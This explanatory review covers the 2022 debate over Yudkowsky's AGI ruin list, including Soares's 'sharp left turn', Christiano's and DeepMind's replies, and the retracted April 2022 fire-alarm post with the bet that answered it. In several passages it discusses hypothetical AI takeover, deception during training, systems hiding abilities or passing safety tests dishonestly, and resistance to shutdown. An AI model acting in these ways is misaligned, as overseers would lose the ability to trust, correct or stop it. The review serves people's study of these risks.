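Soares, MIRI's executive director, developed two of these themes in the following weeks. His June 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem* expanded on the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in games and simulations. The systems pursue goals described in plain English, let designated characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system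 begins to reason well about matters far outside its training, and the company finds that the system's good behaviour does not extend to those matters. Soares called this moment the "sharp left turn".

He explained it by picturing a well that a system slides into as it improves. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so they all push a system towards general ability. The well does not determine the system's goals, and no comparable force pulls those towards what people want. The same lessons also make patches, such as a willingness to be switched off, look like errors to be overcome. None of this requires a system to rewrite its own code, just as humans far outstripped chimpanzees without being able to redesign their brains.

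Unlike Yudkowsky, who had stressed how lethal the problem was, Soares insisted that it was a normal scientific problem, perhaps a little harder than others humanity had solved. He was pessimistic because he saw almost nobody working on it. In a July follow-up, he went through about a dozen research plans in mostly imaginary conversations with their supporters, warning that he had probably misrepresented some of them. He asked whether each plan would still work after the sharp left turn.

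One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful. Soares answered that nobody knew how to make a highly capable system keep pursuing even a simple goal, such as turning as much matter as possible into diamond. Truthfulness is harder to specify, because it depends on what the operators understand and on which omissions count as deceptive. Another proposal, associated with Christiano, was to train a second network to report what the first one knows. Soares expected the second network to fail to keep up when the first invented new concepts. If it did keep up, it would be another powerful system that somebody had to align.

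Several supporters hoped that training would correct bad goals as fast as it added abilities. Soares replied that much of the ability might come from elsewhere. Most of what modern humans can do is stored in their culture and textbooks rather than in their genes, and an AI might likewise learn a great deal through its own reasoning, without any training signal about goals. This matters to his case because if training remained the main source of new abilities, the people supervising it would have many more chances to intervene.

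Soares endorsed work on interpretability and attempts at political cooperation, though he doubted either would be enough. He gave more credit to John Wentworth's research on whether different minds tend to form the same concepts. If they do, people might learn to identify an AI's concepts and direct it towards a chosen one. Soares doubted the idea would work, but said it addressed the right problem, and he was slightly surprised at how many of the plans did so to some extent. He forecast "death by problem not assailed", though a hundred such projects with different assumptions might have given him hope.

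At the end of July, Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) put the chance of ruin at more than 90% within the lifetimes of people then alive. The figure covers only misaligned AI, not deliberate misuse. He argued that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. A leading organisation must have a workable strategy and enough time, researchers must solve the technical problems, and managers must tell real solutions from false ones and keep the technology from leaking.

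Soares anticipated the objection that multiplying many probabilities produces a misleadingly small number. Ten independent hurdles, each with an 80% chance of success, leave an 11% chance of clearing them all. If one common cause determined all ten results, the chance would stay at 80%. He agreed that the hurdles are linked, mainly by humanity's general competence, and that the true chance of survival is higher than the product. But he judged that competence to be low, citing the United States government's response to COVID-19. His figure of more than 90% depends heavily on this judgement about institutions, and one pandemic is relevant but limited evidence for it.

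### Which premises carry the near-certainty

When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for an explicit version of the argument, Yudkowsky's colleague Bensinger (2023) gave one with five premises in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He warned that people's real reasons are a judgement from many lines of evidence, not a strict deduction. His version separates two claims. The first is that AGIs will have dangerous incentives if their builders make no effort to prevent it. The second, which he calls a "much stronger claim", is that even the most careful builders will fail when they try to make a system powerful enough for a pivotal act. The first claim is enough for serious alarm, but near-certainty of ruin requires the second.

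Some items on Yudkowsky's list matter more to the conclusion than others. Builders would have to overcome all the obstacles to training and inspection, so refuting one of them, such as the item about imitating human writing, changes little. The argument that builders must face those obstacles is more fragile, because it depends on three premises all being true: an early AGI could overpower everyone else, rivals would follow soon unless someone stopped them, and no weak, safe system would be enough to stop them. If each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true, all three together have a 73% chance, and the chance of catastrophe by this route can't exceed that, however many obstacles are added. To put the chance above 95%, a person would have to be more than 98% sure of each premise.

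Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, examined what follows if no single AI is ever able to take over. He thought this was possible if power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving, and worth working towards. A group of AIs might still be able to take over by cooperating, or several might seek power separately at about the same time and overwhelm human efforts to stop them. These dangers are harder to avoid, since people may need some powerful AIs to restrain others. But catastrophe would then require many systems to go wrong, whereas in Yudkowsky's version one is enough. Yudkowsky's items on deals between superintelligences therefore become much more important if no single AI can take over.

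If governments could halt AI development everywhere, the deadline would disappear. Researchers would still have only one critical try, but they could take decades to prepare for it, and Yudkowsky's remark about the future textbook implies that this would help enormously. A pivotal act would be less necessary if progress were gradual and many developers could use moderately capable AIs to supervise other systems and strengthen defences. No project would then have to jump from harmless systems to one that can overpower the world, and AIs would be trained in conditions closer to those in which they are used. Yudkowsky replies that somebody less careful would soon build the stronger system anyway, but this reply depends on his assumption that the defenders could not keep up.

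Having one critical try does not by itself make failure likely. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water, which is a critical try with respect to whether it contains a deadly poison, but nobody worries because there is so little reason to expect any. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, having learned what they needed in less dangerous conditions. The likelihood of failure with a powerful AI depends on how much people can learn about it from weaker ones, and Christiano and other critics focused their objections on this point.

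Readers were still arguing about Yudkowsky's position on this when he restated it in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). Some commenters thought he had often written as if experiments before the critical try could teach almost nothing, while others said he had always meant that they would not teach enough. The 2022 text mostly supports the second reading, since Yudkowsky acknowledges there that earlier information is valuable. But he does not estimate how much knowledge will carry over or how much the builders will need, and the claim that it won't be enough depends on both.

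He relies on evolution to fill that gap, but evolution is a single case and differs from AI training in important ways. Natural selection had no foresight, was not aimed at giving humans the goal of spreading their genes, and could not examine their thoughts or change its methods when they began to use contraception. Soares conceded that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did. Yudkowsky dismisses such differences as rationalisations, because no other known process has produced general intelligence. The example shows that a process can select hard for one thing and produce minds that want another, but not that this happens nearly every time, whatever the trainers do.

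A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also presents the opposite argument, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Its author attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AIs will act on their own rather than under supervision, and ends up mostly pessimistic. A reader who finds the two sides equally convincing could still consider AGI extremely dangerous, but would have no reason to put the probability of catastrophe at 95% or 99%.

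### The evidence behind the list

Yudkowsky mentions four AI systems by name.

| System | Year of release or announcement | Item | Use in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2017 | 1 | Evidence that an AI can pass human ability without human examples |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | 2 | An answer to critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 7 | An example of a harmless use of AI that would not stop rival projects |
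| GPT-3 | 2020 | 33 | An illustration of how little anyone knows about what happens inside a large network |

OpenAI had not released GPT-4 in June 2022, and Yudkowsky mentioned it only in a joke about sending it onto Twitter to improve public debate. He does not mention Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2, Gato or any other result from that spring. Of the four systems he names, AlphaZero matters most to his argument, but only as support for the claim that AI can exceed human ability. The other three provide an answer to one old objection and a couple of illustrations.

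He bases his claims about alignment on human evolution, MIRI's unsuccessful work on shutdown, and general reasoning about how training works. None of this evidence was new in 2022, though his conclusions from it may have been. The list's current observations are about people. He says that the heads of some large laboratories openly disdained talk of AGI safety and that nobody had a credible plan. As in April, he gives no date for AGI, and the deadline in his argument is counted from when the first developer can build a dangerous system.

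Soares discussed what recent language models could do, without naming any from that year, but said he learned little from this. He thought a GPT model's ability to answer moral questions was poor evidence in either direction about the difficulty of alignment, because he expected systems to do well on such tests before the sharp left turn. He acknowledged that sceptics might remain sceptical until it was too late, since he believed that most of the advance evidence was already available. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn might too, but he could not say in advance which levels.

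## Researchers who accepted the danger but not the near-certainty

Several people who read Yudkowsky's list in the summer of 2022 accepted that the danger was real, but not that ruin was nearly certain. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who does not work in AI safety, went through the list item by item in *On AGI Ruin* (2022), dated 13 June. Christiano published the most detailed reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), on 19 June. On 12 August, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), in which eight members of the team rated Yudkowsky's claims.

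### What Christiano granted

Christiano listed 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement, and the agreements alone sound pessimistic. He thought powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and he considered this much more likely than humanity destroying itself with physical technologies. He thought such systems could plausibly exist soon, and he doubted that people would agree about the danger before there was a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year.

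He did not expect agreement to help much either, because the world's response might well be useless. In 2019 he had given humanity about a 50-50 chance of rising to a large and unfamiliar challenge, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence. He also thought most intellectuals badly overestimated how long AI would take to go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition. He expected years rather than decades, with a real chance of months.

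Christiano also accepted much of the technical case. He thought people probably could not safely train an arbitrarily intelligent system to pursue any reward as hard as possible. He shared Yudkowsky's worries about inner alignment and deception during training, and agreed that many alignment projects avoided the central difficulties and that no existing plan was likely to work without major revision.

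### What people can learn before the critical try

Yudkowsky said that builders must get alignment right on the first critical try. Christiano agreed, but thought Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to study, standards of interpretability they could not yet meet, and open theoretical questions. But companies could build valuable products without being forced to solve alignment, and they had no clear way to tell which experiments resembled the real danger. Christiano concluded that having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder scientifically.

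Christiano applied this to deception, which Yudkowsky expected to hide many later problems. He thought researchers could study deceptive behaviour in advance. If they failed to solve it, they would die whatever the later problems were, and if they solved it, they could go on to study the others. The order in which the problems appeared would therefore make little difference to the overall chance of success. Mowshowitz also thought deception would be easy to produce early, since people deceive constantly and even dogs and cats can do it. He worried more about problems nobody can think of, because nobody can prepare for those individually.

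In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc reviewed the list and Christiano's reply, and thought Christiano had overlooked Yudkowsky's concession that researchers could try to provoke later problems early. That leaves the two men disagreeing about how well this would work, which neither tried to measure.

Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky that alignment would have to hold through a "drastic" shift from low to high intelligence. He argued that no foreseeable way of building AI required developers to align a weak system and then rely on that alignment in a very powerful one. They could keep training as intelligence gradually increased.

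He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He expected humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction to have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the process carefully, he thought it might not break down until human abilities were far beyond today's. The comparison answers the objection that evolution had no foresight, but it assumes that breeders can tell friendly animals from those that only act friendly.

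### Help from AI systems

Christiano's optimism depended heavily on how useful he expected AI to become before it was catastrophically dangerous. He expected AI systems to start making small contributions, such as suggesting research ideas, finding faults in them and proposing fixes, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could do that, he thought, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. Self-improvement would then leave less time for safety work but increase the amount done each month. Christiano admitted that this did not eliminate the problem, since people who can't solve alignment have limited grounds for thinking that their AIs will.

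Yudkowsky objected to this in his list, claiming that no output humans can check is powerful enough to save the world. Christiano thought this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in virtually every field checking work is much easier than producing it. Mowshowitz had given an example from mathematics. An AI might prove theorems that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, would never have proved, and occasionally cheat on a step, but Tao could still catch the cheating by reading the proofs.

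Mathematics is easier to check than alignment research, however, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both worked on alignment for years, yet they disagreed about which existing research was any good. Someone checking an AI's alignment proposals would face the same difficulty, and the AI might also be trying to mislead them.

Commenters under lc's essay were still arguing about this in April 2026. One, Habryka, said AI companies can most easily train systems on tasks whose results are easy to verify, which favours software development over conceptual alignment work. lc replied that some safety tasks also have checkable results, such as finding cases where a model has gamed its reward. Another commenter thought the published results for automated safety research were already stronger than those for automated capabilities research. Habryka did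 not consider those safety results central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

### Gradual and sudden gains

Yudkowsky expected fast gains in capability that would break many safeguards at once. Christiano expected AI to improve itself by doing research and development in much the way people do. He thought systems would gradually get better at this, so there would be no special threshold at which an AI became "smart enough to improve itself".

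He also doubted that a system could hide its abilities while waiting for a chance to take over. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and this training removes systems that hold back. So before any system could design molecular nanotechnology, another would have done something slightly less impressive. By then AI would either have killed people in what he called "more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. He did not think Yudkowsky's scenario of sudden doom from a single failure fit that world.

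Soares had answered an objection of this kind in his essay on the sharp left turn, published a few days before Christiano's reply. He pointed out that natural selection had worked continuously and still produced a species whose abilities rose sharply above those of every other animal. He knew the usual responses, such as that natural selection was not an intelligent designer or that the decisive step was the invention of culture. He did not argue further, and wrote that disbelieving in the hard problem was a sure way to avoid working on it. Christiano thought Yudkowsky applied the comparison with human evolution poorly, so the dispute was about how to interpret that one example.

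Danger can increase suddenly even when capability improves gradually. A commenter on lc's essay imagined a series of models, each better than the last by the same amount. The early ones can't deceive their developers, so every safety test gives a reassuring and correct result. Then one more step of the same size produces a model that can pass the tests dishonestly and tamper with the training of its successors. In that case, capability could improve as steadily as Christiano predicted and developers would still get little warning.

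*Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's retrospective on 2022, called the two camps "Prosers" and "Poets". "Prosers" comes from "prosaic alignment", which means aligning systems built with roughly existing methods. One participant in the discussion suggested that both camps could accept gradual progress followed by a jump to superintelligence. They would then mainly disagree about how difficult it is to stop at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people. Christiano wanted to use such a system for alignment research.

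### Whether anyone needs a pivotal act

Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Many such contributions could greatly reduce the risk even if no single one was decisive.

Christiano also objected that a laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's supply of powerful computers could use the same strength to dictate a new world order, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret and how effectively governments would respond. He thought a policy success big enough to restrain dangerous AI would be historically unusual, but he gave it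 much better odds than Yudkowsky gave survival.

DeepMind's respondents mostly sided with Christiano. They agreed that somebody had to end the period of acute risk, but not that a small group had to do it in a single unilateral act. One thought most of the world would support building limited systems instead of a hugely ambitious AGI, and that the few who wanted the AGI should be restrained. Mowshowitz was closer to Yudkowsky, though he thought people might find an easier pivotal act, perhaps one that didn't require an AGI. He gave little weight to the lack of public proposals, because anyone with a workable idea would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

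According to lc, Yudkowsky later treated the gentler measures as far from sufficient. If a single careless project can destroy the world, better research and regulation must reach every such project in time. Christiano's alternative avoids the dangers of a unilateral act, but it depends on many institutions acting sensibly, and Christiano had just said he did not trust them to.

### How much confidence the arguments can bear

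Many of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky were about overconfidence. He thought Yudkowsky raised good considerations and supported many of them with clear arguments, but asserted conclusions much stronger than those arguments justified. He also thought the list contained little new evidence, and that Yudkowsky mostly reasoned from first principles or drew controversial conclusions from undisputed facts.

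Christiano argued that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility was little evidence about whether corrigibility was possible. He said society had spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concluded that nobody knew how hard alignment was. He thought it might be very hard, and that people might fail even if it was easy.

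Christiano also thought Yudkowsky readily assumed that a future AI would find some way around any safeguard, even if nobody could say how, but seldom allowed that future researchers might find a better version of a research proposal after he found a flaw in one version. Christiano wrote that hopes, like dangers, can be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several might be enough. His research concentrated on cases where nearly everything goes wrong, but he thought much of humanity's chance of survival came from easier cases.

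Recent AI results played a small part in this argument. Yudkowsky thought people could not train a powerful system by having it imitate human thought. Christiano said that five years of progress in language models were significant evidence against this, though he named no result from that spring. He now gave something like a 50-50 chance that such systems would be economically competitive when transformative AI arrived. This made him more hopeful about alignment, because a system that reasons in steps resembling a person's should be easier to supervise.

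Christiano had written that AI systems might make human contributions to alignment obsolete while still being worse than people in many ways. In the comments he agreed that this claim was wrong, though he still thought the AI systems' expected contribution might be large compared with humans'.

He complained that Yudkowsky's record was impossible to assess because so many of Yudkowsky's predictions applied only to some later stage of AI. lc came to share this complaint. Christiano had predicted that early transformative systems would learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects alongside people, which lc thought described AI in 2026 well. Yudkowsky's usual answer, as lc reports it, is that one can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders unable to check his confidence before the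 outcome arrives. Correct predictions about the early stages also don't settle what happens at the end. One commenter added that Christiano had made mistakes too, and had recently given only a 40% chance of a slow takeoff by his own definition, which requires the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles in one.

### How DeepMind's alignment team rated the list

The eight DeepMind respondents rated claims on a scale from "agree" to "disagree" and added anonymous comments. They spoke for themselves rather than for the company or all its safety researchers. Krakovna's summary lists the nine claims with the most agreement, the four with the most disagreement and the sixteen on which the team was most divided. The table gives examples.

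| Response | Claims |
|---|---|
| Most agreement | Human ability is not a ceiling; an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over; training on a goal does not reliably instil it; corrigibility conflicts with reasoning towards a goal |
| Most disagreement | Somebody must perform a pivotal act; researchers confuse two unsolvable approaches to alignment; nobody knows how to train others to notice lethal problems; surviving worlds would already have a plan |
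| Most divided | The world can't agree to avoid AGI; weak AI is not enough; fast gains will break many safeguards at once; capabilities generalise further than alignment; no checkable output could save the world |

The team largely accepted that a powerful misaligned system would be lethal and that ordinary training might produce one. Its members disagreed about whether people could cooperate to avoid building such a system, or use weaker AI to help them. Yudkowsky's near-certainty depends on people being unable to do either.

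The ratings probably overstate how far the team agreed with Yudkowsky. Krakovna noted that people often accepted a claim as worded but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk, and that scoring the two separately would have worked better. For example, two respondents mostly agreed with the claim about the first critical try but called it misleading and cited Christiano's objection to it. Another accepted that detecting a murderous plan in one system would not show anyone how to build a safe one, but said that such a discovery would massively improve humanity's position by transforming the debate among researchers, governments and AGI laboratories. This is almost a direct answer to Yudkowsky's April scenario, in which DeepMind's managers see the warning and carry on.

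Krakovna had not repeated the survey, but in a later note she guessed that the ratings probably still held for the team, perhaps with some movement towards disagreement. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has since told Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. But he considers the possibility plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

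### Mowshowitz's sympathetic reading

Mowshowitz came closer to Yudkowsky's position than the other respondents did. He condensed the list into ten propositions, ending with doom, and fully accepted five of them for practical purposes. Those included the claims that an unsafe AGI kills everyone quickly and that methods that work on weak systems will fail on powerful ones. He even accepted a claim he thought the list only implied, that work intended to make AI safer had so far done more harm than good by advancing AI's capabilities.

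He was least convinced that five other groups would be able to build a world-destroying AGI within two years of the first. He acknowledged that rivals sometimes keep pace, as when several groups had recently learned to generate images from text at about the same time. But people have also overlooked useful ideas for long periods, or ignored inventors who tried to tell them. An AGI might require an insight that its discoverers keep secret, or skill that competitors lack. Anyone who stole the code would still need the competence to use it.

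Mowshowitz also thought a system aligned with the flawed judgements of human raters might be good enough. It would tell people what they liked to hear, as politicians do, but he thought he or Yudkowsky could probably use it for a pivotal act without killing a billion people. He saw something like corrigibility in humans who accept losing power under a procedure because they value the procedure more than the outcome. He admitted that this usually breaks down when the stakes are high enough, which is the case that matters most for AI.

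He thought the probability of doom would be unacceptable even if all these doubts were justified, and that they barely changed what people needed to do.

### The same models, different odds

In his April comment on log odds, Christiano gave his own estimate of the risk as 20% and Yudkowsky's as 99%. These are survival odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 99, which differ by a factor of about 400, or between eight and nine bits. Moving from the first estimate to the second would take evidence about 400 times more likely in a doomed world than in one that survives. No model result from 2022 was nearly that informative about survival, and both men had seen the same results.

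Differences over timing also explain little of the gap between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky's list gave no dates, and Christiano accepted that dangerous systems might exist soon. A reader of Christiano's reply suggested that most of Christiano's disagreements would stand even if he put the chance of a technological singularity by 2030 at 50% instead of 15%, although his probability of doom should then rise significantly.

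Christiano published more detailed estimates in April 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons connected with AI, such as more destructive wars | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

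The last figure adds takeover, the 9% for other deaths, and 15% for other lasting failures, such as a permanent dystopia. He warned readers not to treat any of the numbers as precise. Fortune (2023) reported that in a podcast interview that same spring, he spoke of perhaps "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Even then, the odds of avoiding doom would be about a hundred times better than under the 99% chance of doom he had attributed to Yudkowsky.

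## The alarm over one week's papers in April 2022, and the bet against it

*It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* was written entirely in response to PaLM, SayCan, Socratic Models and DALL-E 2, which had all appeared within a few days. Citing them as evidence, its author thought it more than 30% likely that faster hardware and a shift in companies' priorities would make AI systems extremely dangerous between spring 2025 and spring 2029. The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, by contrast, had almost nothing to do with that spring's models.

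The fire alarm is also the central image of an older essay by Yudkowsky, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley filled a room with smoke while students answered a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argued that an alarm lets people act without fear of looking foolish. He predicted that there would never be one for AGI, because people could always dispute what the warning signs meant. The alarm post's author wanted the leaders of effective altruism to sound one anyway, and asked whether Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, should do it.

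### From four papers to an agent that plans

The argument depends on one step, which is turning these advances into "an agentic system capable of long-term decision-making", meaning one that pursues a goal over many steps. The author thought it "altogether possible" that a moderate amount of further work would soon achieve this. In an earlier wording, the author wrote that it "should not take long". One reader called that a pretty strong claim and said the rest of the post did not justify it. The author agreed and said the post was meant to coordinate people who already found the step easy.

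The author explained some of the reasoning in comments, writing that the papers contained a large part of what someone would need to build an AlphaGo for the real world. AlphaGo chooses a move by considering possible moves and replies, estimating who is winning in each resulting position, and picking the most promising line. EfficientZero, a program from 2021, does something similar in Atari games without being told the rules. It learns to reduce the screen to an internal description, predicts how each action will change that description, and searches through the predictions. The author asked readers to imagine an EfficientZero whose internal description was in ordinary language, and then to say which of its parts nobody had shown to work in the past week.

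The author did not say which paper would supply which part, but a plausible match is easy to find. Socratic Models could put sights and sounds into words, PaLM could reason in words and so might predict the results of an action, and SayCan could choose what a robot should do next. DALL-E 2 has no obvious role. The author guessed that the combination would be roughly as capable as a dog, leaving aside movement, and that nobody could predict what it would do at a thousand times the scale. The author thought joining the parts would almost certainly fail at first, but gave it more than a 30% chance of working after about five years of research by many groups. The post's headline figure therefore seems to be a guess about this one engineering project.

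The papers lacked a way for such a system to learn from the long-run consequences of its choices. AlphaGo and EfficientZero play, receive a score, and use it to improve their estimates. None of the four systems did this over a long task. PaLM had learned to predict text, and SayCan scored only the robot's next skill. Small errors also add up over a long plan. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step plan about 60% of the time, but a hundred-step plan less than 1% of the time. A game-playing program can start again after a mistake and always receives a score, but an agent in the real world often can't do either. Five years of research might have solved these problems, but the four papers were little evidence that it would.

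One reader also pointed out that language models failed at arithmetic on numbers longer than those they had trained on, and that GPT-3 was hardly better at this than GPT-2. DeepMind had programmed AlphaZero's search procedure by hand, which the reader took as a sign that existing networks could not learn it. The reader had no idea whether such limits would last for years or disappear after one big paper. Another reader thought these systems got their intelligence from people and would not acquire skills that no human had demonstrated. The author accepted that this might make rapid self-improvement less likely, but replied that large numbers of AIs as clever as a human genius could still end civilisation.

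When a reader asked for the full case, the author claimed not to have time to write it. The reader didn't believe this, given the stakes, and said that if timelines were so short, the whole movement needed to see the evidence. The author then called the details "a bit of an infohazard", since they might give irresponsible people a research plan. Even if that fear was reasonable, the author was asking a movement to change its strategy because of an argument its members couldn't check.

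### What the author withdrew

The author called for action but offered little of a plan. The author wanted advocates to win over AI researchers and then seek limits on computing power, and suggested in the comments that cloud companies could check customers' code before renting out GPUs, governments could monitor the supply of chips, and a strong social stigma could discourage anyone from building an uncontrolled AGI. The author thought these measures would easily gain a decade. One critic replied that nine countries had acquired nuclear weapons, at least four of them against the wishes of the non-proliferation regime, even though the weapons require scarce materials, and that a similar record with AGI would be a failure. The author answered that anyone who understood the alignment problem would see that launching an AGI meant their own death. Another reader thought governments would still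 race to build systems just short of AGI for their military and scientific value.

A commenter who had spent time around the movement's leaders feared that "nothing real would happen, we'd spend our chips", and that people would end up in a complicated plot with no real chance of working. The commenter offered to argue for any strategy that seemed likely to succeed. Another thought a successful alarm would most likely lead to hasty policy, with poorly targeted bans and power shifting from researchers to government agencies that the movement could not influence.

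The author had also written that "crying wolf isn't really a thing here", because within three years AI's effects on society would be too large to deny. A critic objected that many things affect society, which is very different from a 30% chance of catastrophe. Since the author had named no event that could prove the post wrong, they could claim in a few years to have been basically right. The critic put the chance that a fast takeoff had already begun at less than 1%.

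The author answered all three critics with the same note, which said that their comments and others had led to the retraction. The author also told the last critic that the two of them still disagreed about the probabilities, but that the post had been too vague about what might go wrong.

In the retraction of 10 April, placed above the original text, the author called the post "rash and ill-conceived" and apologised for it. The author withdrew the call to pull the alarm because it was unlikely to produce the careful, coordinated effort the situation required, and because of the new doubt about rapid self-improvement. The author still believed that the week's news had shortened timelines across the field, and stood by "my claims on roughly-human AGI probability", although the post's figure of over 30% was for "extremely dangerous levels of capability", which is not quite the same claim.

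Marginal Revolution joked that LessWrong was one of the few places where people could be shamed for not being Bayesian enough. It also said the author deserved some sympathy, because a pandemic is easiest to stop early, when it is hardest to persuade anyone that strong action is necessary. Waiting until nobody can object to an alarm therefore has a downside too, although the critics' complaint about the missing plan would apply whenever the alarm was raised.

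### How far one week moved people

The author's reaction can be compared with that of the commenter who worked in machine learning and whose timelines had been shrinking for fifteen years. The commenter gave a reason for each revision. The table converts the estimates into approximate calendar dates.

| When | Reason for the estimate | Years until AGI | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | The time needed to emulate a human brain, judged from studies in neuroscience | 60–90 | 2067–2097 |
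| After AlphaGo, 2016 | Shortcuts that the first estimate had missed | 40–60 | 2056–2076 |
| After GPT-2, 2019 | A second rethink, with a fuller understanding of the field | 15–30 | 2034–2049 |
| By April 2022 | Repeated success in making models larger, and rapid growth in spending on computing | 2–15, with 80% probability | 2024–2037 |

Within the last range, this reader thought 6 to 12 years most likely. The reader also thought the dates in Cotra's 2020 report, *Bio Anchors*, were somewhat late. People can lose significant parts of their brains and still be generally intelligent, the reader reasoned, so a machine might not need to match a whole brain. None of this depended on that week's papers, and the reader had been scared "for a while now".

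The person who raised the alarm never said what probability he or she would have given in March, so it is harder to tell how much the papers changed that estimate. Going from 10% to 30% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of almost four, while going from 25% to 30% requires only about 1.3. The smaller increase is possible, since a Metaculus question, as one reader noticed, already implied about a 25% chance of AGI before April 2029. Forecasts on a similar question with a stricter definition were about a decade later. Another reader disputed the claim that the site's forecasts had barely changed, reporting that the median for AGI had moved from 2043 to 2039 within the week.

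### A bet on seven events

Barnett and Besiroglu called the alarm's forecast "strongly overstated" and feared it would push the leaders of effective altruism to act hastily. They offered to bet that no more than one of the following seven events would happen by a set date.

| Subject | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a set of multiple-choice examinations in 57 subjects | An AI scores above 80% in every subject |
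| Spending on training | A laboratory trains one model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to rent |
| MATH, the set of competition problems on which Google later tested Minerva | An AI scores above 90% without a calculator |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems with its first program, which must pass every test |
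| International Mathematical Olympiad | An AI wins a gold medal |
| Household robot | A robot washes dishes and puts them away, with an error rate below 1%, in less than 120% of the time a person takes |
| Tesla's self-driving software | It makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, including mistakes that a human driver corrected |

A laboratory was much more likely to meet the spending condition by reaching $1 billion than by using 10³⁰ operations in a training run. PaLM's training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a run of 10³⁰ would be some 400,000 times larger.

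Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, they asked anyone betting against them to risk three dollars to win one. On average, a taker would make money if the chance of two or more events was above 50% by the 2026 date, or above 75% by the 2030 date. Tomás B. took the 2026 version for $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500.

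The alarm's author said they would take the 2026 version of the bet too, though Barnett and Besiroglu did not list the author among the takers. The author praised their post as an example of constructive disagreement and gave it as a reason for the retraction.

### What the bet could test

One commenter was puzzled that Barnett and Besiroglu presented the bet as an answer to the alarm. The commenter argued that a person could put the chance of extremely dangerous AI at 30%, as the author had, and still refuse a bet that required more than 75% confidence in two of the listed events. Barnett replied that the events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one. He wrote that he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while AI still could not drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematical word problems.

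The alarm's author feared a system that would be extremely good at writing software but hardly better than existing systems at understanding the physical world. Such a system could be dangerous while self-driving cars and household robots still failed. Of the seven events in the bet, the author expected only the MMLU and APPS scores, and perhaps the two mathematical ones. Another reader remarked that an AGI might become dictator of every country on Earth without being able to wash dishes. If the author and this reader were right, Barnett and Besiroglu could win the bet and still be wrong about the danger. They could also lose because models had become good at exams, even if no one had built an agent that could carry out long plans.

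Accepting a bet also doesn't show that a person expects to win it. Barnett said after the offer that he thought he would more likely than not lose the 2030 version, which he had accepted because of the odds. With a 40% chance of winning $1,500 and a 60% chance of losing $500, for example, his expected profit would be $300. One critic said that even odds on such achievements by 2026 already amounted to a short timeline. Barnett disagreed, because he expected a long gap between good benchmark scores and a transformed economy.

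Readers who expected disaster had another reason to decline, since money would be worth little to them if they were dead or living in an unrecognisable world when they collected it. One pointed out that a winner of the 2030 version would lock up the stake for nearly eight years for a 33% return, which is less than 4% a year and below the expected return of an index fund. The economist Bryan Caplan had solved this problem in a bet with Yudkowsky by paying him at the start, with Yudkowsky to repay him with a profit if the world survived. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a series of two-year contracts instead. Nathan Helm-Burger was not worried about such details, because he was betting on frightening progress by 2030 rather than the end of the world.

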